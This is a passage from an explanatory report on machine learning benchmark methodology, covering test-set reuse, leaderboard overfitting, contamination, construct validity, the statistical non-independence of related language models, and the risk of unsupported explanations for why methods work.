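| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
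| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images it accounts for only about one point either way. That leaves overfitting to the old images, or some difference between the old images and the new ones. To separate these, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newer models had more opportunity to overfit, since their designers built on years of earlier scores. If overfitting were the main cause, a gain on the old images would have brought a smaller gain on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

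This argument needs a correction because a model with accuracy close to 100% makes few errors, so it loses fewer points on somewhat harder images than a weak model does, whether or not it has overfitted. Recht and colleagues suggest allowing for this by converting each accuracy into a position on the normal curve. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model and a much older method lost the same amount, 0.45 standard deviations. On ImageNet, PNASNet lost slightly more than AlexNet, 0.36 against 0.31. The difference is equivalent to about 1.5 points of accuracy, so the newer ImageNet models may have overfitted a little, but not much.

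Recht and colleagues also tested directly how the choice of images affects accuracy. For each new image, they recorded what share of the workers agreed that it belonged to its class, and they built three versions of the ImageNet test set, all with correct labels. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the new images matched the original level of agreement, and 2.1 points higher when they had the highest agreement. A detail of the labelling process could therefore move scores by 14 points, about the range spanned by all but the weakest neural networks in the study.

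This test would not detect overfitting if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking would be the same, and newer models would show no extra loss. Such overfitting would make the published accuracies wrong, but it wouldn't affect a comparison between two models.

### Kaggle

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared models' scores on the public and private parts of Kaggle test sets. Kaggle normally divides its test data at random, so both parts come from the same source, and the study didn't have to match new images with old ones. Teams get no feedback on the private part until the contest ends, so a model that does much better on the public part has probably overfitted.

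The team studied 120 contests, some with tens of thousands of submissions. In most, public and private scores were nearly the same. Even among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gap was usually less than one point of accuracy. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had larger average gaps. One did not divide its data properly, one used recordings from only seven people, and three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer.

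Roelofs and colleagues also compared these gaps with a *null model*, which assumes that nobody overfitted and that the gaps came only from the random division of the test data. Large gaps were more common than this model predicts, especially among the top submissions. They conclude that mild overfitting may have occurred, but not enough to matter. They suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, which is ten times as many as the library has.

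Reusing a test set probably does less harm because teams may behave somewhat as the Ladder requires and because their models resemble one another. In the example of 100 equally good library models, the winner's score was about three points too high because the models made unrelated mistakes. If their results were as closely correlated as those of the library's two models (0.67), the excess would be about 1.8 points.

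Roelofs and colleagues studied scores rather than ranks because tiny random differences can reorder a leaderboard when scores are close. In a 2014 contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle physics data, the team leading the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), that team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Even without such tuning, the top submissions are often hard to separate. In the photo quality contest, Blum and Hardt compared the top public submission with the next nine on the private data. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only two of the nine differed significantly from it.

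On Kaggle, scores held up better than exact ranks, whereas on the rebuilt ImageNet, ranks held up better than scores. These results are compatible because scores carry over when the new data come from the same source and the test set is large, while ranks carry over, even to somewhat different data, when the models differ enough in performance.

### A dataset built to be different

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, asked whether the famous model designs of the ImageNet years would also have won on a very different dataset. They built one the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 classes, but chose unrelated classes that ImageNet doesn't contain. They took pictures from across the web and used software to assign them to classes based on their captions. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong.

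They then trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to designs of the early 2020s. Accuracy was far lower (about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet), but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. The relative gains also matched, with the best design about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

Salaudeen and Hardt knew the order they hoped to find, so they could have kept tuning until the designs ranked in that order. To prevent this, they decided in advance how much tuning to do and gave every design the same amount.

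Salaudeen and Hardt's experiment tests more than the rebuilt ImageNet does. Recht and colleagues gave new images to models that other people had already trained, while Salaudeen and Hardt trained every design again on different data, so their result is about algorithms rather than trained models. However, they picked nine designs that had been influential and represented notable changes. A design that did well on ImageNet by luck, and that nobody found useful elsewhere, would probably not have been included. They also found overlapping error bars for most of the best designs when they trained them on CIFAR-10, and they cite earlier work in which rankings carried over less well to small, old datasets.

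### Rankings as the product of benchmarks

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2026) generalizes from these results, arguing that the main scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking of models, not their scores. A model's 83% accuracy on ImageNet doesn't predict its accuracy on other photographs, but its rank above another model is a good guide to which will do better. In an article of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised restricting access to the test set, but researchers put it on the internet. According to the textbooks, this should have failed, yet ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade.

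In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the statistician David Donoho similarly attributes the field's speed to a combination of shared data, shared code and open competition, which he calls *frictionless reproducibility*. When anyone can download the current best method, run it and try to beat it, good ideas spread quickly and bad ones are soon beaten. Recht's objections to error bars rest on much the same view.

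The rebuilt test sets and the Kaggle study are good evidence that statisticians' warnings about reuse were too pessimistic for ordinary research. They don't show that the theory was wrong, because the formula for fixed models gives only an upper limit on error, and the attack shows only what a determined cheat could do, not what most researchers will do. The contests with large gaps were mostly ones a statistician would have worried about, with tiny test sets or data that weren't divided at random. The claim that open competition caused the progress is harder to test, because computing power and the amount of data grew enormously in the same years.

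The rebuilt test sets support the second claim on the ladder, that the winning model would also do better on new questions, if its lead is clear. ImageNot supports the third and fourth claims, that the algorithm is better on average and on other datasets, but only for large differences and only in image classification. Stable rankings give almost no support to the fifth claim, about why a model improved, because a better design keeps its rank whether or not its designers know why it works.

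Even with these results, chance alone could explain the library's lead of 1.5 points on 1,000 questions. The score itself also matters to the library. If accuracy falls from 81% to 70% on next year's questions, staff will have to redirect 300 questions in every thousand instead of 190, even if the new method still beats the old one.

### Language models and their training data

All the ImageNet designs were trained on the same images, so a higher test score usually meant a better design. But companies train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, and outsiders rarely know exactly what those collections contain. *Contamination* means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data. A model that gets 80% of new questions right, but has memorized the answers to one test question in ten, will score about 82%. That two-point gain is bigger than the advantage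 the library's new method had, and only models trained on the leaked questions get it.

Training on material similar to the test also distorts comparisons between models, even if no test question leaks. Hardt compares this to two students, one of whom is weaker but has crammed for the exam. He recommends giving every model the same preparation before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. When the models were tested as released, their ranking on one benchmark poorly predicted their ranking on another. After every model received the same extra training for each benchmark, the rankings agreed well.

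This is encouraging for Hardt's thesis, but the new rankings measure how well models learn a task, whereas most people use a model without further training. Equal preparation also doesn't remove memorized answers, and new questions are a better check for those. For example, DeepScaleR's lead over R1-Distill was about as large on the 2025 mathematics exam as on the 2024 one, which suggests that it didn't come from memorizing the 2024 problems.

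Many language model benchmarks combine several tasks into one ranking, which can make the order of two models depend on which others are included. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third. A's average rank is then better, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two weaker models that lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task, and its average rank becomes 2.0, while B's is still 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way. He concludes that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years don't extend to these benchmarks. Averaging scores instead of ranks would avoid this problem, but the result would then depend on how each task is scaled.

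### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, seems well protected against contamination. Users enter any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The requests change every day, so developers can't simply have a model memorize the test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these votes and found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, luck alone would put the best score about two standard errors above the average. If the versions differed in quality, the company would be right to release the highest-scoring one, but its published score would still be too high on average. Readers also can't tell from the public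 score how many versions the company tried.

The companies also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had received about 20% and 19% of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received about 30%. To see whether this mattered, they trained a model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They regard this as overfitting to the Arena, but some of the gain could reflect better answers to the kinds of request that people make.

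Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena, and they disclosed this. They recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. The Ladder wouldn't solve this problem. It limits what a team can learn from its scores, but a company that tests 27 versions under 27 names gets 27 separate chances at a lucky result.

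### Whether a benchmark measures what its name promises

A ranking can be stable even if the test measures the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or medical knowledge.

ImageNet has problems of this kind even though its rankings carry over well. Its contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that, for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would count as correct. Two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would count as wrong, even if the dog was sitting in a street next to a mailbox. About a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label, but the benchmark accepts only one. When experts supplied all the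 suitable labels, the order of the models stayed largely the same, but the gaps between them shrank. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from guessing which label ImageNet would use.

Language model benchmarks are often named for abilities broader than image classification, such as "reasoning". Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, screened 46,114 articles from six major conferences and journals and reviewed 445 that presented benchmarks. Many used vague or disputed definitions of the ability they were meant to test, and 27% used at least some material chosen because it was easy to obtain. Only 16% used error bars or statistical tests to compare results. The review doesn't show that most of these benchmarks rank models wrongly, but without a definition of reasoning, nobody can check whether a benchmark's questions cover it.

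Two benchmarks can rank models similarly without measuring the abilities they are meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, recommends checking that a test's scores agree with those of related tests and differ from those of tests of other abilities. If a model's rank on a reasoning test always matches its rank on a test of general knowledge, the reasoning test may be measuring general knowledge. Two tests can also agree because they share a flaw, such as rewarding models for a particular answer format.

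Suppose the library's researcher publishes the 1,000 questions under the name "Understanding the Public". Even if the new method came first in every library in the country, the researcher would have shown only that it is better at choosing a department.

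## Related models and datasets as evidence

Researchers often try to learn what makes a model good by comparing models that other people have trained. Suppose a researcher collects twenty language models and finds that the ones with more computer code in their training data score higher on a reasoning test. If one company adapted ten of the models from a single base model, and a second company adapted the other ten from another, the researcher may have closer to two independent observations than twenty.

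Evolutionary biologists face the same problem when they compare species. *A phylogenetic approach to comparative genomics*, by Dewar, Belcher and West, gives the example of perching birds. These birds all have wings because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so their thousands of species don't count as thousands of separate cases of wings evolving.

### Felsenstein's argument

A *phylogeny* is the tree of descent that links species. In the early 1980s, biologists usually tested whether two traits, such as brain size and body size, were related by plotting one point per species and fitting a line. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, objected that the usual tests treat every point as an independent draw. That would be reasonable if all the species had split from one ancestor at the same moment and evolved separately ever since. But if eight species are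 four pairs of close relatives, they provide little more information than four independent points, and a test that treats them as eight independent points will produce significant results too often.

Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20 close relatives. He simulated two traits that changed at random and independently of each other. The traits were significantly correlated across all 40 species but not within either group. This happened because the two groups differed by chance in both traits, and a straight line always fits two group averages perfectly. He calculated that the 40 species were equivalent to about three independent data points.

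Neither a rank-based test nor random sampling of species corrects for shared ancestry. The rank-based test gave nearly the same result as the ordinary test, with a p-value of 0.065 instead of one below 0.05. If two ancestors each produced 100 nearly identical species, a random sample of 50 from the 200 still contains only two independent cases.

### Independent contrasts, step by step

Suppose the twenty language models look like this:

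| | Family A (10 models) | Family B (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of code in the training data | 12% | 32% |
| Average score | 61 | 71 |
| Standard deviation of each | 3 points | 3 points |
| Correlation within the family | 0 | 0 |

Across all twenty models, the correlation between code and score is 0.82, and an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.00001. But the whole pattern comes from the difference between the two families. The second company may also have used more text, better filters or a larger team, and any of these would correlate with the scores just as well.

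Felsenstein's solution was to replace the species with differences between them, called *independent contrasts*. He assumed that traits drift at random along each branch of the tree, and that the variance of the change is proportional to the branch's length. The difference between two neighbours then depends only on what has happened since they split, so it is independent of differences elsewhere in the tree. The procedure is:

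1. Choose two neighbouring tips of the tree and subtract one's values from the other's, for both traits.
2. Divide each difference by the square root of the two branch lengths added together. This puts all the contrasts on the same scale, because longer branches allow larger differences.
3. Replace the two tips with their common ancestor. Estimate its values as an average of the two, giving more weight to the tip on the shorter branch.
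4. Lengthen the branch below the ancestor by *v*₁*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂), where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the lengths of the two removed branches, because the ancestor's values are only estimates.
5. Repeat until one tip is left.

This example uses two models from each family. A1 has 10% code and scores 62, A2 has 14% and scores 60, B1 has 30% and scores 70, and B2 has 34% and scores 72. The branch from each base model to its variant has length 2. The branch from the root of the tree to each base model has length 7, which Step 4 increases to 8.

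| Contrast | Difference in code | Difference in score | Summed branch lengths | After dividing by the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 − A1 | +4 | −2 | 4 | +2 and −1 |
| B2 − B1 | +4 | +2 | 4 | +2 and +1 |
| B − A | +20 | +10 | 16 | +5 and +2.5 |

More code is associated with a lower score in one model family and a higher score in the other. The large gap between the families shrinks the most because their base models had the most opportunity to diverge.

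The twenty models give 19 contrasts, 18 within the families and one between them. If every variant comes directly from its base model, the correlation across the contrasts is 0.13, which is no evidence of a link. Code may still be useful, but these twenty models aren't enough to tell.

The answer depends on the tree's branch lengths. If the branches from the root to the base models had length zero, so that all twenty models were equally related, the same procedure would give the original 0.82. Biologists can estimate branch lengths from DNA, but machine learning researchers have not agreed on a unit for the distance between two language models.

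Felsenstein suggested that researchers who don't know the whole evolutionary tree compare pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, and count how often the species with more of one trait also has more of the other. This discards at least half the data. For language models, the method only requires knowing which models share a base. The researcher could form five pairs in each family and count how often the model trained on more code scores higher. As with the three-seed procedure described earlier, no result can be significant with fewer than six pairs.

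### Findings that survive and findings that don't

This correction can change a study's conclusion. Plants use an enzyme called rubisco to capture carbon dioxide, and biologists had proposed that it is slow because it has to be selective. A study of 27 species supported this trade-off, and a later study of 304 species seemed to confirm it. Dewar and colleagues describe a re-analysis of the larger dataset that accounted for phylogeny. The share of variance explained by the trade-off fell from 37.4% to 2.2%. Adding species had not solved the problem, because the added species were also related to one another.

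Languages also descend from one another. In *Computational Typology*, Jäger (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 between the number of speakers and the number of distinct sounds across 1,182 languages, but it disappeared within language families. Languages that put grammatical markers at the front of words also tend to use prepositions, and in a sample of 422 languages, changes in these two traits were still correlated along the branches of the language tree (a correlation of 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.62). So researchers can't assume that a correlation across related cases is either true or false.

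### Pseudoreplication and clustering

*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) defines a broader mistake, *pseudoreplication*, as testing for a treatment effect when the treatments have no true replicates or the replicates are not independent. In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher tests whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of one metre in a lake than at ten by placing eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant result shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth might differ as much. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 ecological experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

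Comparing two algorithms by training only one model with each is the same mistake. The test questions correspond to the bags, and the training runs correspond to the spots.

Treating related species as independent replicates fits Hurlbert's definition of pseudoreplication. The problem is harder to deal with here than in the ecologist's experiment, because the ecologist can move the bags but nobody can rerun mammal evolution.

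Clustering is also a simpler problem than shared ancestry. Miller treats questions about different passages as unrelated, so the clustered standard errors need only one level of grouping, whereas a phylogeny has groups within groups. Models can be related at several levels too. Two variants of one base model are close relatives, two base models from one company may share training data, and models from rival companies may have learned from the same web pages. Dewar and colleagues make the same point about biologists who analyse families instead of species, since the families are also related to one another.

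### Trees of language models

Machine learning has so far borrowed parts of this argument. Arcadia Science's *Phylogenies and biological foundation models* (2025) applies it to the data used to train biological foundation models, which are large general-purpose models of DNA or proteins from many species. Thousands of plant sequences for one gene may include only a few that really differ, and a model trained on them may do badly on animals. Related sequences can also end up in both the training and test data, which makes the test too easy.

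Arcadia Science estimated that 4.2 million vertebrate proteins amount to about 1.8 million "effective" ones. The number of independent points in Felsenstein's sense could be much smaller, because the calculation uses only the differences in length among the last branches of each tree. In Felsenstein's example, 200 species descend from two ancestors. If their last branches were all equally short, the method would count 200 effective species instead of two.

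To correct a comparison between language models, a researcher needs to know how they are related, and developers often don't say. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, reconstruct the relationships from what the models write. They give each model 128 unfinished pieces of text, collect 32 continuations of each, and compare the first four characters. In their analogy, the unfinished texts are genes and the continuations are variants of those genes. The similarity of two models is

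Σ*P*₁*P*₂ / √(Σ*P*₁² × Σ*P*₂²)

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of each model's continuations that begin in a particular way, and the sums run over all texts and all beginnings. It equals 1 if the models' continuations have identical distributions and 0 if they never overlap. A standard algorithm from genetics then turns the similarities into a tree.

The method recovered the correct tree for five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history is published. On 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped the families correctly. Some models from different developers (OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model) ended up close together, probably because they were trained on similar web text. The tree therefore reflects shared data as well as descent, which is useful here because either can make two models' scores similar.

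Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict scores on six benchmarks. They fitted the prediction on every family but one and tested it on the family they had left out. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68, which suggests that even different families are not fully independent. But the unfinished texts came from mathematics and programming, and strong models may continue them alike just because they get them right. In that case, a tree built from these similarities would partly reflect ability, and using it to correct a comparison of ability would be circular. Felsenstein warned of a similar problem with inferring a tree from the traits under study.

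### Models that make the same mistakes

Related models also often make the same errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, by Bradley (2024), sorts language models into a taxonomy using only their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that shared errors are more common between models with the same developer or base architecture. They are also more common between accurate models, so ancestry isn't the only cause.

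Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether similar writing predicts shared mistakes. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better each pair's responses compressed together than separately, since texts with a common structure compress better together. They removed the part of this measure that response length and character frequency could explain. Then they checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks.

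Models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers, after controlling for their accuracy and the similarity of their responses in meaning. The effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), and it was about half as large when meaning was measured better. Panels of five models chosen for their diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of equally accurate models not chosen for diversity.

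The 38 models form 703 pairs, and each model appears in 37 of them. Tieman and Markou therefore resampled whole models instead of pairs when they calculated the uncertainty on each benchmark. This is better than treating the pairs as 703 independent observations, but it still assumes the 38 models are independent, although they come from only 20 providers. Resampling whole providers would be more cautious and would probably widen the intervals.

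Relatedness matters whenever researchers count models as evidence. If three judge models from one developer give the same verdict, they provide less evidence than three independent judges would. Likewise, a training method that improves five models from one family may depend on something peculiar to that family, as training with random rewards seems to have done with Qwen models.

None of these studies uses a tree to correct a test of whether some design feature improves scores. Three studies are too few to show that nobody does this, but all the examples of a full correction in this report come from biology and linguistics. Biologists also had to be persuaded to take phylogeny into account in their statistics. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) credit Felsenstein's paper with forcing them to do so, and Dewar and colleagues complain that researchers who compare genomes still do so inconsistently.

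### Datasets from a common source

Datasets can also be related. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of an older collection of small images, and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, reuses questions from the earlier MMLU. Demšar's tests count each dataset as a separate observation, so using related datasets can make a result look stronger than it is.

Suppose a new method beats the baseline on all eight datasets in a suite. If the datasets are independent and the methods are equally good, the chance that either method wins on all eight is 2/256, or about 0.008. If the eight datasets come from three sources, and datasets from the same source always favour the same method, the chance is 2/8, or 0.25.

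In reality, the leads on related datasets will be similar without always agreeing. If the leads on *n* datasets all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Eight datasets with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. Adding more datasets of the same kind can never raise this above 1/*r*, which here is 2.

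The *r* in this formula is the correlation between the leads, not between the scores. Two datasets from one source may both be hard for every model and still differ in which method does better on them. They then count as nearly independent for the comparison.

Researchers can address this problem better with a weighted average than with independent contrasts. Contrasts measure whether two traits change together, and subtracting one dataset's lead from another's removes the average lead that the researcher wants to know. Suppose the new method leads by 2 points on each of five datasets from one source, and by 0.5, 0 and −0.5 points on three unrelated datasets. The plain average is 1.25 points. Averaging within the first source and then across the four sources gives 0.5. Linguists do something similar to estimate a typical value for the world's languages. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic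 comparative methods help* (2022) calls the results "genealogically-sensitive averages".

### Mixed ancestry

One objection is that the ancestry of language models doesn't form a tree. Developers can merge two models by averaging their parameters, or train one model on another's answers. R1-Distill, the starting point for several of the reasoning models discussed earlier, in effect has two parents, because it began with the parameters of a Qwen model and was then trained on text written by DeepSeek's R1.

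Mixed ancestry is a good objection to independent contrasts, which need a tree. It is a weaker objection to the general idea that related models aren't independent evidence, because it makes models less independent. Other fields face the same problem, since bacteria pass genes to unrelated species and languages borrow from their neighbours. Jäger acknowledges that a tree doesn't account for contact between languages, and that methods combining descent with geography are at an early stage.

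Instead of a tree, a regression can use a table of how similar each pair of models is expected to be. Such a table can show a merged model as close to both of its parents. Researchers have to choose the numbers in the table, and for language models these will be rough. Dewar and colleagues suggest repeating an uncertain analysis with several plausible trees to see whether the conclusion changes, and researchers could do the same with several tables.

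The ancestors of language models are often still available, unlike those of species. Anyone can download Mistral 7B, for example, and test it alongside its descendants. Yax and colleagues treat this as a complication, because their tree-building method assumes that ancestors are extinct. But it helps greatly when comparing scores, because subtracting the base model's score from each descendant's removes most of what the descendants inherited.

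### Whether family effects are enough

A researcher could also do without the tree and include each model's family in the analysis, to separate differences between families from differences within them. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) lists this among the usual approaches in linguistics, along with the cruder method of choosing one language from each family.

Jäger tested how much the tree adds. In both his cases, more than four fifths of the improvement in fit (on a logarithmic scale) came from adding families, and the rest came from the tree. Family effects alone gave the right conclusion for the sounds and speakers, but for the prefixes and prepositions they left a correlation within families that could have been anywhere from −0.67 to 0.98. Only adding the tree showed that it was positive.

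Family effects seem the sensible choice for most comparisons of language models, because the trees are usually shallow, with many variants close to one base model, and the branch lengths would be guesses. But neither method solves the problem in the example with two families. If code varies mainly between the families, the researcher needs more families.

### Training the models again

The best way for a machine learning researcher to address Felsenstein's problem is to take one base model, train it further with and without the extra code, and repeat this with several seeds. The two groups then have the same ancestry, which biologists studying mammals can't arrange, so ancestry can't explain the difference between them.

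When researchers can run that experiment, they should prefer it to any correction. Twenty runs from one base model reliably show what the code does to that model, but they provide little evidence about other models. To claim that code helps language models in general, researchers have to repeat the experiment on several base models that are as unrelated as possible, and use the number of base models, rather than the number of runs, as the sample size.

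Outsiders also can't retrain the largest models, because training is too expensive and companies keep their training data private. They can only compare the models that companies release.

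## Explaining why a method works

Suppose a researcher trains several unrelated base models with and without extra code, and the code raises their scores on a reasoning test. The experiment shows that the code helps, but not why. The code may have taught the models to solve problems in steps, it may have replaced worse text, or its long files may have taught the models to keep track of details. Authors often choose one of these reasons and present the higher scores as support for it, although any of the three would explain them equally well.

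The fifth claim on the ladder is that an algorithm is better for the reason its authors give. The reason matters because people use it to predict where else the algorithm will help. If the library's new method works better because it corrects spelling mistakes, it should help little at a library whose website already has a spellchecker. If it works better for some other reason, it might help there just as much.

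### How biologists came to distrust good stories

Evolutionary biologists have argued about claims of this kind for sixty years. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George C. Williams argued that biologists should call something an adaptation only when they really need to. He objected to the habit of finding a job for every trait just because natural selection produces traits that do a job well. A flying fish has to get back into the water to survive, but gravity is enough to explain its return. Williams also described a fox that walks to a henhouse through deep snow. Its feet leave a path that makes the next trip easier, but this is no reason to conclude that a fox's paws are for clearing snow.

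Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the criticism famous in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). Resting a dome on round arches leaves tapering triangular spaces between the arches, which Gould and Lewontin called *spandrels*. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin thought that many traits of organisms are by-products like these. They also complained that biologists accepted adaptive stories because they were plausible, and when they gave one up, usually just looked for another.

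In an experiment on mountain bluebirds, a researcher put a stuffed male near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and again afterwards. The resident males attacked it less on the later visits, and the researcher concluded that males guard their mates only while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have learned that the stuffed bird was harmless. Showing it to other males for the first time after laying would have distinguished between the two explanations.

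Gould and Lewontin could say that a trait might be a by-product, but not how often to expect one. For changes in DNA, Motoo Kimura's *neutral theory* (1968) gives an expectation of this kind. Kimura proposed that most DNA changes that spread through a species make no difference to survival and spread by luck. A population of *N* animals has 2*N* copies of each gene. If each copy has a chance μ of a neutral mutation per generation, 2*N*μ new mutations appear. Each has a chance of 1/(2*N*) of eventually replacing all the other copies, because every copy is equally likely to be the one whose descendants take over. Neutral changes therefore accumulate at the rate

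2*N*μ × 1/(2*N*) = μ

whatever the size of the population.

Biologists use neutral evolution as a null model. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman compared one gene in three species of fruit fly. Within the species, they found 2 variations that alter the protein and 42 that don't. Between the species, they found 7 differences that alter the protein and 17 that don't. If all these changes were neutral, the ratio of the two kinds should be about the same within and between species, so the 17 differences that don't alter the protein should come with about 0.8 that do. Finding 7 instead suggests that selection spread most of them.

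Michael Lynch applied the same reasoning to larger features in *The Frailty of Adaptive Hypotheses for the Origins of Organismal Complexity* (2007). Animal genes contain long stretches of DNA that cells cut out before making a protein, and biologists had suggested various benefits for them. Lynch argued that such features can spread even if they are slightly harmful, because chance outweighs weak selection in a small population. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that reduces its carrier's offspring by one part in 100,000 is still about 80% as likely as a neutral mutation to take over a population of 10,000, but has practically no chance in a population of 100 million. Animals have much smaller populations than bacteria, so this would explain why their genomes contain more of this DNA. Some of it may be useful now, but a biologist who says it arose because it was useful has to rule out the simpler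 explanation that it spread by chance.

### The case for asking what a trait is for

John Maynard Smith had answered earlier criticism of this kind in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). He held that biologists who model a trait as the best possible are testing particular assumptions about what the animal gains and what limits it, not whether nature always finds the best. Geoffrey Parker, for example, measured how many eggs a male dung fly fertilizes as mating goes on and how long he needs to find another female. From this he calculated that a male should stop after 41 minutes, and real males stopped after about 36. The prediction could have been badly wrong. A critic can still object that biologists will always find another limit to add to the model to close the remaining gap.

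The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that biologists need such hypotheses because they study organisms much as an engineer studies an unfamiliar machine, by guessing what its parts are for. He added that builders can fill the corners under a dome in several ways, so even the spandrels were partly a choice.

Some guesses about function have led to discoveries. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later.

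The computer scientist Naomi Saphra describes another success in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. The tawny-flanked prinia is an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each female. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage, but the naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help a female tell her own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in prinia nests. Species that the finch often uses have eggs that differ more from one female to the next than other birds' eggs do, though the comparison must account for shared ancestry. Better evidence comes from birds that people have introduced to islands without such parasites, where the birds' egg markings become plainer over the generations.

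Finding places where camouflage and recognition predict different things helped researchers choose between the two explanations. A general suspicion of adaptation would not have helped, because both explanations are adaptive.

### Four possibilities for a component

These distinctions carry over to machine learning by analogy. They apply to a component that a researcher adds to a method and also to a structure that appears inside a model during training. In the library's case:

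| What may be true | Parallel in biology | What the researcher would find |
|---|---|---|
| The spelling part helps by correcting misspelled words | Markings that help a bird recognize its eggs | The gain is mostly on misspelled questions |
| It helps for another reason, such as turning capitals into lower case | The same markings, mistaken for camouflage | Most of the gain remains when the part only changes capitals |
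| The trained model has a neuron that responds to misspellings, but only as a by-product | A spandrel | Training that prevents the neuron costs no accuracy |
| The spelling part does nothing, and the lead came from luck or tuning | A neutral mutation | The lead remains without the part |

The overall score of 81.0% is compatible with every row.

### Batch normalization

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. *Batch normalization* is an extra step between layers that makes many networks train much faster. Training handles examples in small batches. For each number *x* that a layer computes, batch normalization takes the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* over the batch and replaces *x* with

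γ(*x* − *m*)/*s* + β

where the network learns γ and β, so it can still choose a different mean and spread.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing *internal covariate shift*. This is their term for the change in the early layers' outputs as those layers learn, which forces the later layers to keep adapting to new inputs.

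"Batch Normalization: Accelerating Deep Network Training by Reducing Internal Covariate Shift" presents strong evidence that batch normalization speeds up training. An image classifier needed 31.0 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet without batch normalization and 13.3 million with it. With a higher learning rate and several other changes as well, the classifier needed 2.1 million. The paper has much weaker evidence for its explanation, which is that batch normalization speeds up training by making the inputs to each layer more stable. In a small network trained on MNIST, the inputs to one typical neuron were more stable with batch normalization. This shows that stability and faster training occurred together, which could also happen if neither caused the other.

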